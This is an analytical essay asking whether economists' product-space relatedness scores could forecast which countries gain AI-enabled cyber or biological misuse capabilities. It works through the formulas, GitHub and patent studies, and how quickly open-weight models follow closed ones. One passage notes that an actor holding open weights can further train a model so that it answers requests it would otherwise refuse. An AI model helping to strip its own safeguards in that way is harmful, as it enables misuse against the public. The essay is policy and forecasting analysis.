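# Can product-space relatedness predict who acquires dangerous AI-enabled capabilities next?

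## What product-space relatedness measures

The product space is a network that links two economic activities when the same countries tend to specialise in both. Economists developed it to explain why some countries move into new industries more easily than others. The main finding is that countries usually add activities related to those they already have, so a country with shirt factories is more likely to start making blouses than jet engines. Relatedness is a score between 0 and 1 for how close a given activity is to those a country already has.

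A monitoring body might want to use that score for a purpose the economists did not intend. Suppose an agency has to warn governments when another country is about to gain a dangerous AI-enabled capability, meaning the ability to do large-scale harm with the help of AI, mainly by attacking computer systems or designing biological agents. The agency can watch only a handful of countries closely, but it has a table of the goods each country's firms export, the software its programmers write, and the fields in which its scientists publish. If new capabilities build on existing ones, the table should help the agency decide which countries to watch.

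In 2025, several AI companies released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an AAP press release on an international expert review. AAP also reports that an AI agent finished in the top 5% of entrants at a large hacking contest that year.

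### The 2007 network

Two physicists and two development economists introduced the network in *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues, 2007). They assumed that productive inputs are fairly specific. For example, an oil pipeline cannot carry fresh fruit, but a cold store for one kind of fruit can be used for another. They criticised existing theory for explaining a country's exports by broad quantities such as labour, land and capital, or by its general level of technology.

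The data, which a National Bureau of Economic Research project had cleaned, gave the value of each country's exports in 775 product classes. The proximity of two products is the likelihood, from 0 to 1, that a country that successfully exports one also exports the other. Most pairs were only weakly related, with 65% of proximities below 0.2. The strong links were concentrated in a dense core of metal products, machinery and chemicals, and in separate clusters for garments, textiles and electronics within a sparser periphery that also included fishing, farming and mining. Industrialised countries occupied the core. Sub-Saharan African countries exported few kinds of product, all of them far out in the periphery.

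To see how countries move through the network, the researchers looked at products that a country exported in 1990 at less than half the level expected from the product's share of world trade. They compared cases where the product had become a speciality by 1995 with cases where exports were still below half the expected level, and excluded those in between. For 79% of products, the countries that developed the speciality had, on average, more of the product's neighbours in their export baskets than the countries that did not.

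A second test measured only the proximity between a new product and the closest product a country already exported well. The chance of taking up the new product within five years was almost nil at a proximity of 0.1 and about 15% at 0.8. Since roughly 85 in 100 very close opportunities remained untaken after five years, an agency that watched every country close to a dangerous capability would devote much of its time to countries that do not acquire it.

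Small differences in starting position can matter a lot over time. Hidalgo and colleagues simulated countries that repeatedly take up every product within reach of one they already have. When the simulated countries could cross any link of 0.55 or stronger, Chile and South Korea both reached the core of the product space, but Korea got there much sooner. When they could cross only links of 0.65 or stronger, Korea slowly added a few products near machinery and electronics, and Chile added none. Michele Coscia, in *The Product Space and Country Prosperity*, draws the same contrast between South Korea and Peru. In 1970 Peru had more schooling than South Korea, more land and twice the income per head, but Korea already had two or three products in well-connected parts of the product space.

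Later work found the pattern beyond exports. *The Principle of Relatedness* (Hidalgo, Balland and colleagues, 2018) reported that, in data on exports, patents and research fields, the probability of entering an activity is eight to twenty times as high for related activities as for unrelated ones. *The Software Complexity of Nations* (Juhász, Wachs and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for programming languages. These findings describe what countries did in the past, and predicting new entrants ahead of time is a harder test of the relatedness score.

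### From an export table to a density score

*Economic Complexity Alignment and Sustainable Development* (De Wettinck, De Bruyne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the three steps of the calculation in what is now the usual form.

The first step decides what each country specialises in. Let $X_{cp}$ be the value of country $c$'s exports of product $p$, $X_c$ the country's total exports, $X_p$ the whole world's exports of the product, and $X$ the whole world's exports of everything. Revealed comparative advantage (RCA) divides the product's share of the country's exports by its share of world exports:

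$$RCA_{cp} = \frac{X_{cp} / X_c}{X_p / X}$$

A country specialises in the product when this ratio is at least 1. Its entry in the table is then 1 ($M_{cp}=1$), and otherwise 0. In the Harvard Growth Lab's *Glossary* example, soybeans made up 7.8% of Brazil's exports in 2010 but 0.35% of world trade, a ratio of about 22.

Next comes proximity. The number of countries that specialise in a product is its ubiquity, $M_p$. The proximity of two products is the number of countries that specialise in both, divided by the larger of the two ubiquities:

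$$\phi_{pp'} = \frac{\sum_c M_{cp} M_{cp'}}{\max(M_p, M_{p'})}$$

If 17 countries export wine, 24 export grapes and 11 export both, the proximity between wine and grapes is 11/24, or 0.46. Dividing by 17 would give 0.65. Dividing by the larger number of exporters is the cautious choice, and it matters most for rare products. If only one country exported a product, dividing by the smaller number would give that product a proximity of 1 to everything else the country exports.

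Relatedness density, finally, looks at one country and one activity it might enter. It is the share of the activity's neighbours in which the country already specialises, with close neighbours weighing more than distant ones:

$$\omega_{cp} = \frac{\sum_{p' \neq p} M_{cp'}\,\phi_{pp'}}{\sum_{p' \neq p} \phi_{pp'}}$$

This version leaves out the activity's link to itself, as does *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). Including that link would lower the score of every country still outside the activity by the same proportion, so their order would not change. Density remains a standard benchmark. *Scarce or Missed Opportunities?* (2026), a study of Latin American exports, compares a newer measure against it.

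Five invented countries are enough to run the whole calculation. The agency's concern is security tools, which serve defenders and attackers alike.

| | Web software | Data science | Security tools | Textiles | Density for security tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | already specialised |
| Country 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Country 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | already specialised |
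| Country 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Country 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ubiquity | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | |

Only Country 1 has both security tools and web software, and the larger ubiquity is 3, so the proximity between the two is 1/3. Countries 1 and 3 have both security tools and data science, which gives 2/3. No country has both security tools and textiles, which gives 0. The three proximities add up to 1, which is the denominator of every country's density.

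Country 2 has both web software and data science, so its density for security tools is (1/3 + 2/3)/1 = 1, the highest possible. Country 4 has web software and textiles, so its density is (1/3 + 0)/1 = 1/3. Country 5 has only textiles, so its density is 0. On this evidence, the agency should watch Country 2 first, then Country 4, and does not need to watch Country 5.

The same table shows how Country 4 could move closer to security tools. Its density is 1/2 for data science and 1/3 for security tools, so it is more likely to move into data science next. If it did, and the proximities stayed the same, its density for security tools would rise from 1/3 to 1. A sensible agency would therefore watch for a move into data science as well as one into security tools.

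Some of the table's results give the agency reason for caution. Country 2 also has a density of 1 for textiles, because the only neighbour of textiles in this example is web software, and that link comes from Country 4 alone. Density measures how much of an activity's neighbourhood a country covers, and a neighbourhood can consist of one weak link. Scores for rare activities are also sensitive to missing data. If the agency had missed Country 3's work on security tools, their proximity to data science would fall to 1/3 and Country 4's density would rise to 1/2, even though Country 4 had not changed. Few countries hold dangerous capabilities, and those that do have reasons to hide them, so errors of this kind are likely.

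Density is also hard to compare across countries, which is what the agency wants to do. Pinheiro, Alshamsi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Shooting High or Low* that a diversified economy such as Sweden or Switzerland has fairly high density for most products, while Angola or Ecuador has low density for most. A ranking by density may therefore show little more than how diversified each country is. They correct for this with relative density, which takes a country's density for an activity, subtracts its average density over everything it does not yet specialise in, and divides the result by the standard deviation. By this measure, countries entered products less related than their average option in only 7.2% of cases between 1965 and 2014. The correction has a drawback for the agency, because a broadly capable country may really be more likely to acquire a new capability than a narrow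 one, and relative density removes that information.

Because export figures fluctuate from year to year, Pinheiro and colleagues counted an entry, the event to be predicted, only if the country had stayed below the threshold for the four years before it and kept its new specialisation for the four years after. This is sound practice for studying past trade, but an agency that waited four years to confirm an entry would be of little use as a source of warnings.

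### Shared capabilities and tacit knowledge

The formulas don't directly measure skills, laboratories or engineers, so the link from density to ability is an inference. Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009) explain it with a Lego analogy in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*. A country is like a child's bucket of Lego pieces, and a product is like a model that needs particular pieces. An observer who can't see into the buckets can learn something about their contents from the models each child builds. If children who build cranes usually build trucks as well, the two models probably share pieces, and a child who has built many models similar to a crane probably has most of the pieces a crane needs. The pieces represent what economists call capabilities. On this reading, a high density for a product means that a country has most of the capabilities that product needs.

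The method leaves open what the pieces are. According to the 2007 paper, they may be institutions, infrastructure, physical factors, technology "or some combination thereof". *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) defines a capability as an input that cannot easily substitute for another, most naturally a specialised skill, but possibly a norm or a piece of equipment such as an oil refinery. Researchers can therefore apply the method without listing what each product requires, but they cannot tell from a proximity score why two products go together. Data science and security tools might go together because both need good programmers, or because both result from rich customers or a generous defence ministry. The score would be the same in each case, but only in the first could the agency infer that the skills are already there.

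Co-occurrence can also mislead when an export is rare because of geology rather than because it demands rare knowledge. *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of raw diamonds, which few countries export. Those that do, such as Botswana and Sierra Leone, export little else.

For most manufactured goods, knowledge is the better explanation, specifically tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Someone can pass on explicit knowledge, such as a weather forecast or the size of the moon, in a sentence, but learning to repair a tooth or run a farm takes years. Hausmann and colleagues argue that if all knowledge were explicit, poor countries would catch up with the technological frontier very quickly. They also describe a chicken-and-egg problem that keeps know-how from spreading. Nobody trains for an industry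 that does not exist locally, and the industry cannot start without trained people. Similarly, an investor will not build cold storage for fruit exports in a country with slow customs and no food-safety certificates, and the certificates are of little use without cold storage. Countries get around the problem by choosing activities that need only one or two capabilities they lack.

Hidalgo and Stojkoski turned this reasoning into a model of growth, which predicts that relatedness should matter more for complex activities and less in economies that already have many capabilities. Trade data and employment data from American and Brazilian cities were consistent with both predictions. For the agency, the first result favours using density, because designing a biological agent is presumably a complex activity. The second result counts against using it for some of the countries best placed to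 design one, because they have highly capable economies, where density is less informative.

The argument depends on know-how travelling slowly. According to the 2018 statement of the principle, knowledge stays in networks of people and in a few places, "while bits and products travel swiftly around the world". A trained AI model is made of bits, yet it may carry some of the know-how that used to exist only in people's heads. How much it carries is perhaps the central uncertainty in applying the product space to AI.

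### Making, obtaining and using

An actor can acquire a capability in three easily confused ways. Making it means producing it oneself, for example by writing attack software or training a model that designs proteins. Obtaining it means getting a copy or access by download, purchase, theft or gift. Using it means applying it effectively, for example to get into a defended network or to turn a digital design into a working organism in a laboratory.

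An actor may be able to obtain a capability without being able to make it or use it. Underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, as AAP reports, so a criminal group can obtain tools it could not have made. In biology, the gap is between obtaining and using. AI systems can write laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments, but Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports the expert review's finding that the added real-world risk remains very uncertain, given the practical barriers to producing biological weapons.

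Economists built the product space to study what countries make, using data on their exports. As Hausmann and colleagues observe, countries do not make everything they use. A country can run an airline without making jet engines, for example. Customs records also omit services and anything a country makes but does not export, which would include most of the code a military hacking unit writes.

Moon and colleagues provide the closest existing application of product-space relatedness to AI. They computed densities for 103 AI-enabling goods, such as memory chips and the optical instruments that inspect semiconductors. Countries with more related opportunities in 2007–2011 later increased the share of these goods in their exports, but the number they specialised in did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The measures leave out software, AI model performance, adoption and access to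 computing power, and the researchers do not offer them as a validated forecast.

By their figures, the United States had an RCA of 0.858 for the 103 goods combined in 2023, below the threshold for specialisation, even though it is home to several of the leading AI developers. RCA measures an activity relative to the rest of a country's economy, so a country with a very large economy can be highly capable in an activity and still fall below the threshold. Misuse depends on absolute ability, and a single competent team may be enough to carry it out.

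Some of these problems can be fixed. Since 2026 the Harvard Growth Lab has used a graded test of specialisation instead of a yes-or-no one, partly to catch industries too small to pass the old threshold. An agency could also use data on code, publications or jobs instead of exports, but Chacua and Hartog (2026), in *Complexity*, warn that assumptions designed for trade may not suit other data. For example, Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*, report that networks of research fields form a ring with no clear centre, so the core and periphery found in 2007 may not appear in other data. Better data would still measure only production, and whether that is enough depends on how actors acquire dangerous capabilities in practice.

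There are three positions on whether relatedness can predict who acquires these capabilities. The first is that the skills needed to misuse AI grow out of skills an actor already has, so the actors to watch are those with related skills. The second is that software and data spread by copying, and reach actors whose existing specialisation doesn't indicate what they can now do. The third is that motive, money and outside help decide who acquires such a capability, and that related skills are either too common to matter or available from someone else.

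## The case that AI and software skills follow existing specialisation

The first position rests on tacit knowledge, which moves mainly with the people and teams who hold it and is easiest for them to reuse on similar tasks. César Hidalgo, Pierre-Alexandre Balland, Ron Boschma and others stated the general version in 2018 as the principle of relatedness, and other researchers have applied the idea to occupations. *Filtering Patent Maps for Visualization of Diversification Paths of Inventors and Organizations* (2015) reviews patent studies that found the pattern in firms and cities rather than whole countries. Breschi and colleagues followed firms that applied to the European Patent Office between 1982 and 1993, and found that closeness between technical fields was a key factor in where the firms diversified. Rigby, and later Boschma and colleagues, found that American cities also tended to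 enter technologies close to those they already had.

Juhász and colleagues argue that software follows the same rule, even though anyone can copy code. Johannes Wachs, one of the researchers, told GitHub, the website that supplied their data, that countries "don't jump randomly between software specializations". A programming language comes with tools, libraries and conventions, which are often harder to learn than the syntax. Companies also need people who know the language, so they tend to choose one that local programmers already use. By this argument, a country that is strong in data analytics and high-performance computing is more likely to move into AI than one with neither.

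AI may need even more unwritten skill than ordinary software. *The network advantage* (Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues, 2026) lists model design, tuning, data curation and the interpretation of results as work that written sources cannot fully convey.

These studies are about economic development, but the argument extends easily to misuse. Someone who has spent years writing operating-system code knows how a computer handles memory, which gives them a head start in finding ways to break it. If such people are scarce and gather where related work is already done, attackers who can build their own tools should emerge from the same places. Likewise, people able to design a new biological agent should come from places already strong in biochemistry and machine learning.

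### Programming languages on GitHub

Juhász and colleagues (*Research Policy*, 2026) ran the most direct test for software. They used data from GitHub, the leading website for storing and sharing open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Every quarter, GitHub publishes how many people in each country upload code in each programming language. It infers the country from the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. After cleaning, the data covered 163 countries and 150 languages from 2020 to 2023.

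Programmers rarely use one language alone, so the researchers grouped the 150 languages into 59 bundles of languages that tend to occur in the same projects. One bundle holds the languages of web pages (HTML, CSS and JavaScript), another those of data science (Python and Jupyter Notebook), and another those of low-level systems work (C, Assembly and Makefile). They gave every project with more than one language the same total weight, so that projects with many languages would not dominate. A project with four languages has six pairs, so each pair counts for one sixth.

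The rest of the method is the same as for the product space, but it counts developers instead of export dollars. A country enters a bundle if it was not specialised in it in 2020 or 2021 but was in both 2022 and 2023. The researchers calculated relatedness density from the 2020 data and checked whether it was higher for the bundles that countries later entered.

There were 42 entries and 722 non-entries, a base rate of 5.5%. These 764 cases are a small part of the 9,617 possible pairings of 163 countries and 59 bundles, so the rate may not hold for the others.

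The statistical model is linear, so the chance of entry rises by the same amount for each step up in density. In the plain version, the coefficient is 0.154, so a rise in density from 0 to 1 would add 15.4 percentage points to the chance of entry. Real differences between cases are much smaller. One standard deviation of density, a common measure of a typical difference, is 0.168. A rise of that size would add 2.6 points, enough to raise a 5.5% chance to about 8.1%.

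The researchers also ran versions with fixed effects. A country fixed effect gives each country its own starting level, because some countries enter more bundles than others in general. A bundle fixed effect does the same for each bundle, because some bundles are entered by more countries than others. With both in the model, the coefficient rises to 0.429, and an increase of one standard deviation adds 7.2 percentage points to the chance of entry. This more than doubles the chance, to between 12% and 13%, and is the effect size the paper reports.

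| Fixed effects in the model | Entry coefficient | Added by one standard deviation | Variation explained (R²) | Exit coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 | 2.6 points | 1.3% | −0.160 |
| Country | 0.349 | 5.9 points | 18.7% | −0.405 |
| Bundle | 0.282 | 4.7 points | 11.8% | −0.190 |
| Country and bundle | 0.429 | 7.2 points | 27.1% | −0.285 |

All these estimates are imprecise because there are only 42 entries. The reported standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 0.2 to 5 points for the plain model's estimate of 2.6, and 1.5 to 13 points for the estimate of 7.2.

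The last column covers exits, where a country was specialised in 2020 and 2021 but not in 2022 or 2023. Countries were less likely to lose bundles close to their other specialities, and the plain estimate is more precise than the one for entries because it draws on 1,544 cases. Russia lost several bundles, which the researchers think probably reflects the emigration of software developers after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If the researchers are right, the Russian case supports the claim that know-how resides in people, and shows how quickly a country's position can change when those people leave. Hidalgo describes software as an industry that depends on highly mobile workers.

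### Which estimate a forecaster can use

The gap between 2.6 and 7.2 points affects how many acquisitions the agency should expect. If it watches 20 countries with average density for some capability, it should expect 1.1 of them to acquire it at the GitHub base rate. If their density is one standard deviation above average, it should expect 1.6 under the plain model and 2.5 under the model with both fixed effects.

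Juhász and colleagues acknowledge that relatedness explains only about 1% of the variation in the plain model. They respond that entry is rare, that R² reaches 27% with fixed effects, and that other studies of relatedness have explained similarly little. The first point is fair, since even a useful predictor has a low R² when the event it predicts is rare. The 27% is less reassuring, because adding dozens of terms to a model raises its R², and the terms added here are starting levels estimated from the same entries the model is meant to explain.

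A country effect for 2022 and 2023 measures how prone that country was to enter new bundles in those years, so nobody could have calculated it in 2021. An agency might use the country's earlier record instead, but it would first have to check that countries that enter many bundles in one period also do so in the next.

Bundle effects are less of an obstacle. An agency concerned with one capability wants to rank the countries that lack it, and a bundle effect adds the same amount to every country's score, so the ranking doesn't change. The model with bundle effects alone is therefore the closest to the agency's task, and in that model one standard deviation adds 4.7 points. Turning the ranking into probabilities is harder, because the agency would need to know how often countries acquire that capability. A new capability has no such record, and even the GitHub data had fewer entries than bundles.

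The country effects also show a weakness in using density to compare countries. The plain estimate averages two comparisons, one between countries and one between the options open to a single country. Since the second comparison alone gives 0.349, the first must give less than 0.154. Density was therefore a better indicator of which bundle a given country would enter next than of which countries would enter new bundles at all. The relative density of Pinheiro and colleagues subtracts each country's average, so it relies on the stronger comparison, within countries, but the agency mostly needs to compare one country with another.

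Even the plain model relies on some hindsight, because the researchers built the 59 bundles from projects active in 2024, after the last of the entries. A forecaster in 2021 would have had to use older groupings. The results held up when the researchers changed the threshold for specialisation. A test on entries not used to fit the model would be more demanding.

The researchers also note that they could see only public GitHub activity, so they missed closed-source software and code on other platforms, and probably underrated countries where most software is of these kinds. They add that four years is a short time for a method designed to study slow structural change. Countries' overall software scores change little from one year to the next, with correlations above 0.92.

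Code data can still reveal abilities that export data misses. On a scale from −1 to 1, Russia scores 0.112 for the complexity of its exports, which are heavily weighted towards natural resources, and 0.872 for the complexity of its software. An agency that relied on export data alone would badly underrate Russian programmers.

### AI research and AI patents

Programming languages are a rough guide to AI skills, since people use Python for many things besides AI. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, applied the method within AI research. They used a statistical method to find 150 topics, such as image processing, mobile robots and machine translation, in about 494,000 papers published in AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021. Two topics are close in their network when the same researchers publish on both. This measure is closer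 to the theory than the original proximity measure, because it tracks people reusing their knowledge instead of countries that happen to do two things.

The researchers then compared the 1990s, the 2000s and the period from 2010 to 2021. When a country gained a new specialisation, it usually already had strengths in neighbouring topics, and its density was much higher for the new topic than for topics it did not take up. National profiles also show lasting differences. China was already specialised in computer vision topics in the 2000s. Japan concentrates on robotics, and the United States developed its advantage in language processing only in the last period.

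Relatedness was associated with research influence as well as output. Zhou and colleagues scored each paper by how well its topics matched the country's existing strengths. Papers scoring about 0.6 were four times as likely to be among the most cited 5% as papers scoring about 0.1. The association remained after they controlled for team size, foreign and company co-authors, year and subfield. This is useful to the agency, which cares more about who becomes good at something than who starts publishing on it.

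The study also involves some hindsight. The researchers built one fixed network from all three decades of papers, so some of the links between topics may have formed after the moves they are supposed to explain. Its horizon of about ten years is far too long for most warnings about AI.

Patents are a step closer to working technology. Xiao and Boschma (2022), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence in European regions*, studied AI patents in 233 European regions from 1994 to 2017, before today's large language models. They found that information and communication technologies were a major and growing source of knowledge for AI inventions, and that regions with a base in those technologies were better placed to start inventing in AI. The effect was stronger in regions that had only recently caught up. This matters for warning because a newcomer is more likely than an established centre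 to surprise an agency. It also fits Hidalgo and Stojkoski's finding that relatedness matters less in economies that already have many capabilities.

Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise connect the rise of AI to knowledge it shares with other technologies. Dibiaggio, Nesta and Vannuccini (2024), in *European Sovereignty in Artificial Intelligence*, used patents and publications from 1990 to 2021 to divide AI competence into techniques such as deep learning, functions such as computer vision, and practical applications. They found that countries innovate more in AI when they combine complementary competences across all three. Density can miss a gap in that combination. It is a weighted share, so a single missing skill barely lowers it, even if the other skills depend on that one. A country could therefore have a high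 density because it is strong in many neighbouring techniques, yet have nobody who can put them to practical use.

### How AI knowledge moves between places

If know-how moves slowly, places should gain from outside knowledge mainly when they already have the people to use it. Research on China gives this some support. Barabuffi and colleagues studied 26 Chinese provinces and province-level cities from 2006 to 2020, using about 176,000 AI papers to trace which regions did research together. Strong regions tend to choose strong partners, which could make collaboration look more useful than it is. To allow for this, they used the number of elite universities founded in each region before 1966, long before the AI boom.

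A 1% rise in AI patenting among a region's research partners was associated with a rise of about 0.05% in its own. This small effect occurred almost entirely in regions where private Chinese firms, rather than state-owned or foreign ones, did most of the high-technology research. The researchers attribute this to private firms' greater ability to absorb outside knowledge, but private firms may instead have more commercial reason to patent what they learn. Which explanation is right matters for misuse, because a state laboratory could learn a great deal from its partners without filing a patent.

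*Owning the Intelligence* (2025) measures knowledge flows between countries using citations from one country's AI patents to another's between 2010 and 2023. By its estimates, doubling a country's stock of AI patents would raise citations between it and another country by more than half, while doubling the similarity of the two countries' AI portfolios would raise them by only about 4%. Geographical distance mattered much less once the model included AI patenting and similarity. Existing AI capability therefore seems to attract knowledge, as the first position predicts, but the amount of capability matters far more than its similarity to the partner's, which is what product-space density is built to measure.

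### From invention to misuse

All of these studies measure public, productive work in the form of uploaded code, published papers and patents. None of them measures attacks on computer systems or attempts to make pathogens. To use these studies to predict dangerous capabilities, the agency has to assume that a place with growing public expertise also has more people who could do harm with it. That is plausible for the hardest kinds of attack software, which require many of the same skills as legitimate systems programming. But an agency using the same data would also flag a country that was training thousands of security engineers to protect its hospitals, because a density score doesn't distinguish them from attackers.

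The threshold for specialisation, which the United States missed in AI-enabling goods, gives even odder results for AI patents. *Owning the Intelligence* reports that China received about 220,000 AI patents between 2010 and 2023, and the United States about 80,000. Yet China's specialisation score was only 0.47, because it also received more than 14 million other patents, while the American score was 5.15. The Cayman Islands scored 4.36, which the paper attributes to companies registering there for tax reasons. An agency that applied the usual cutoff would therefore treat the Cayman Islands as an AI specialist and China as yet to enter the field. Raw counts avoid this mistake, though they favour large countries and low-value patents.

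GitHub data, like customs records, don't include the code of a government hacking unit, and a programmer who routes traffic through another country may be counted there. The public data might still show the universities and companies where such a unit recruits. Density would then be evidence about the supply of talented people, but the agency would need other sources to learn whether anyone was hiring those people for attacks.

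The inference is weakest for actors who use tools that other people made. Researchers writing for the Regional Studies Association examined more than 27,000 families of AI-related patents in Europe and measures of how widely people use AI at work. Only a few rich hubs produced frontier AI knowledge, but workers in most places were already using AI. Anthropic (2025) found that use of its Claude models rises strongly with national income. In Singapore, use was 4.6 times the level expected from population. Use is therefore uneven too, but it follows wealth, so an agency could estimate it from income figures without a relatedness network. In countries with less use, coding tended to make up a larger share of it, and people were more likely to hand whole tasks to the model.

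## The case that software and data spread without related skills

A country that wants to make jet engines has to build factories and spend years training engineers, but it may need only an internet connection to copy a computer program. The second position starts from this difference. Its supporters can accept what the patent and GitHub studies found about where people make software and still doubt that the findings help the agency. Once a skilled team anywhere publishes a dangerous tool, people with none of the team's skills can get it the same day, and nobody can recall the copies.

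The economists who developed the principle of relatedness agree that files spread quickly but claim that know-how does not, so the dispute is about how much of a dangerous capability fits in a file. If nearly all of it does, the agency's question loses much of its meaning, because every country can obtain the capability on the same day and there is no next country to predict. If only a small part fits, most people who download the file won't be able to do much with it, and those who can will still tend to come from places with related skills.

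### What an actor can copy

The strongest example is a trained AI model. Training produces the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. If a model is open-weight, anyone with enough storage can download its weights and run it on suitable hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026.

Running it is harder. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, puts its size at 3 trillion parameters, which take up 3 terabytes at one byte each, or 1.5 terabytes at half a byte. A good consumer graphics card has a few tens of gigabytes of memory, so the actor needs to buy or rent data-centre machines and find someone to operate them. That person needs the skills of a systems administrator, which are much more common than those of the researchers who trained the model.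 Smaller models need less hardware and expertise. According to *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, a review by the AI research group Epoch AI, the best open models that run on one consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier in 2025.

An actor who has the weights can also adapt the model by training it further on chosen examples, perhaps so that it answers requests it would otherwise refuse. This takes more computing power than running the model, and some experience of training. Using the model well takes knowledge of the task, since the user has to notice when an answer is wrong. Almost none of this would show up in the agency's table. Trade data would list any servers the actor bought as exports of the country that made them, but there would be no such record if the actor rented servers or already had them.

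Source code needs less computing power, and most programs run on an ordinary laptop, although installing one can mean tracking down the right versions of several others. Adapting a program takes a person or an AI model that can read the language it is written in. Using an attack tool well also takes some knowledge of the systems it targets. GitHub's figures count only people who upload code, so they leave out anyone who downloads a program and runs it, or who rewrites it and keeps the new version private. People who upload their changes would alter their country's position only if there were enough of them to push it over the specialisation threshold.

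Datasets give the second position less support. A public list of software flaws is easy to download, but to use it, a person has to know what each column means, which entries are unreliable and what to compute from the rest. Cleaning and combining datasets for a new purpose is skilled work, and much of the skill is tacit. Customs records would not show the download, and GitHub would show only the data-processing code that users uploaded.

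Paid access to a hosted model requires the least from the user. The provider owns and runs the machines, and the customer needs an account and a way to pay. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's launch prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A token is usually a word or part of one, so $10 buys as much text as several long novels. The customer can adapt the model only as far as the provider allows, and the provider can refuse requests or close the account. New customers may also be unable to sign up. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Releasing the weights lets other companies host the same model, so a customer whom one provider turns away can try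 another.

Customs records leave out services, including subscriptions to hosted models, which would not appear on GitHub either but would appear in the provider's logs. For hosted models, the agency would therefore learn more from a few companies than from any table of national specialisation.

In the invented example, Country 5 has a density of 0 for security tools. Suppose Country 1 publishes a security tool and a group in Country 5 downloads it. Country 5 has exported nothing new and nobody there has uploaded any code, so the table does not change and Country 5's density is still 0. The agency would see no reason to watch Country 5, even though the group there now has the same tool as Country 1. A different threshold or a better proximity formula would not help, because the table counts only what countries produce. Download counts might help, but one person can pass a file on to thousands,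 and most people who download a security tool want to protect something.

### How soon the copies arrive, and at what price

The free models would matter little if they were years behind the best ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and counts the days back to when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

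The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in early 2025. These releases show no steady trend.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at roughly 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The lag also depends on the skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for cyber ability. All these figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka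 notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

The lag gives the agency a warning period. When a closed model first shows a worrying ability, a free model with the same ability will probably follow two to ten months later. The agency can make this forecast without data on any country's exports or programmers. The forecast also covers a much shorter period than the relatedness studies, which measured change over years or decades. A country's density could hardly change before the free model came out.

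The price of a given level of AI performance also falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (Epoch AI, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents. At the average rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two.

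The fall in costs slowed from 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. A wealthy actor's head start would therefore shrink fastest in the first few months.

Readers who commented on their article raised two objections. The first was that real work also involves failed attempts and human checking, and those costs probably fall more slowly than the price of a test answer. The second was that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors' money may explain some of the price decline. The first objection matters more for misuse, because an actor who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may have to pay for many attempts or hire someone who can.

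### When AI supplies the missing skill

The second argument is that related skills matter less for using a capability, as well as for obtaining it, if an AI model can do the parts of a task that the user cannot. A downloaded program does not make its user more skilled, but an AI model can explain an error message, write the missing code or suggest what to try next.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a task needs five skills and fails if any one is missing. A strong actor has each skill with probability 0.9 and a weak actor with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The strong actor can then do the task with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and the weak actor with probability $0.6^5 \approx 0.08$.

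Now suppose that AI halves each actor's chance of lacking any given skill, from 0.1 to 0.05 for the strong actor and from 0.4 to 0.2 for the weak one. Their chances of doing the task rise to $0.95^5 = 0.77$ and $0.8^5 = 0.33$. The strong actor is now a little over twice as likely to succeed as the weak one, down from more than seven times as likely.

The effect on a watch list can be larger than these ratios suggest, because weak actors usually outnumber strong ones. With 10 strong actors and 100 weak ones, about 14 could do the task without AI, and an agency that watched only the 10 strong actors would catch 43% of those 14. With AI, about 40 could do it, and the same list would catch only 19% of them, even though the agency's ranking of the actors would be correct in both cases.

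These results depend on how evenly AI helps, as a few variations show.

| What AI supplies | Strong actor | Weak actor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.59 | 0.08 | 7.6 |
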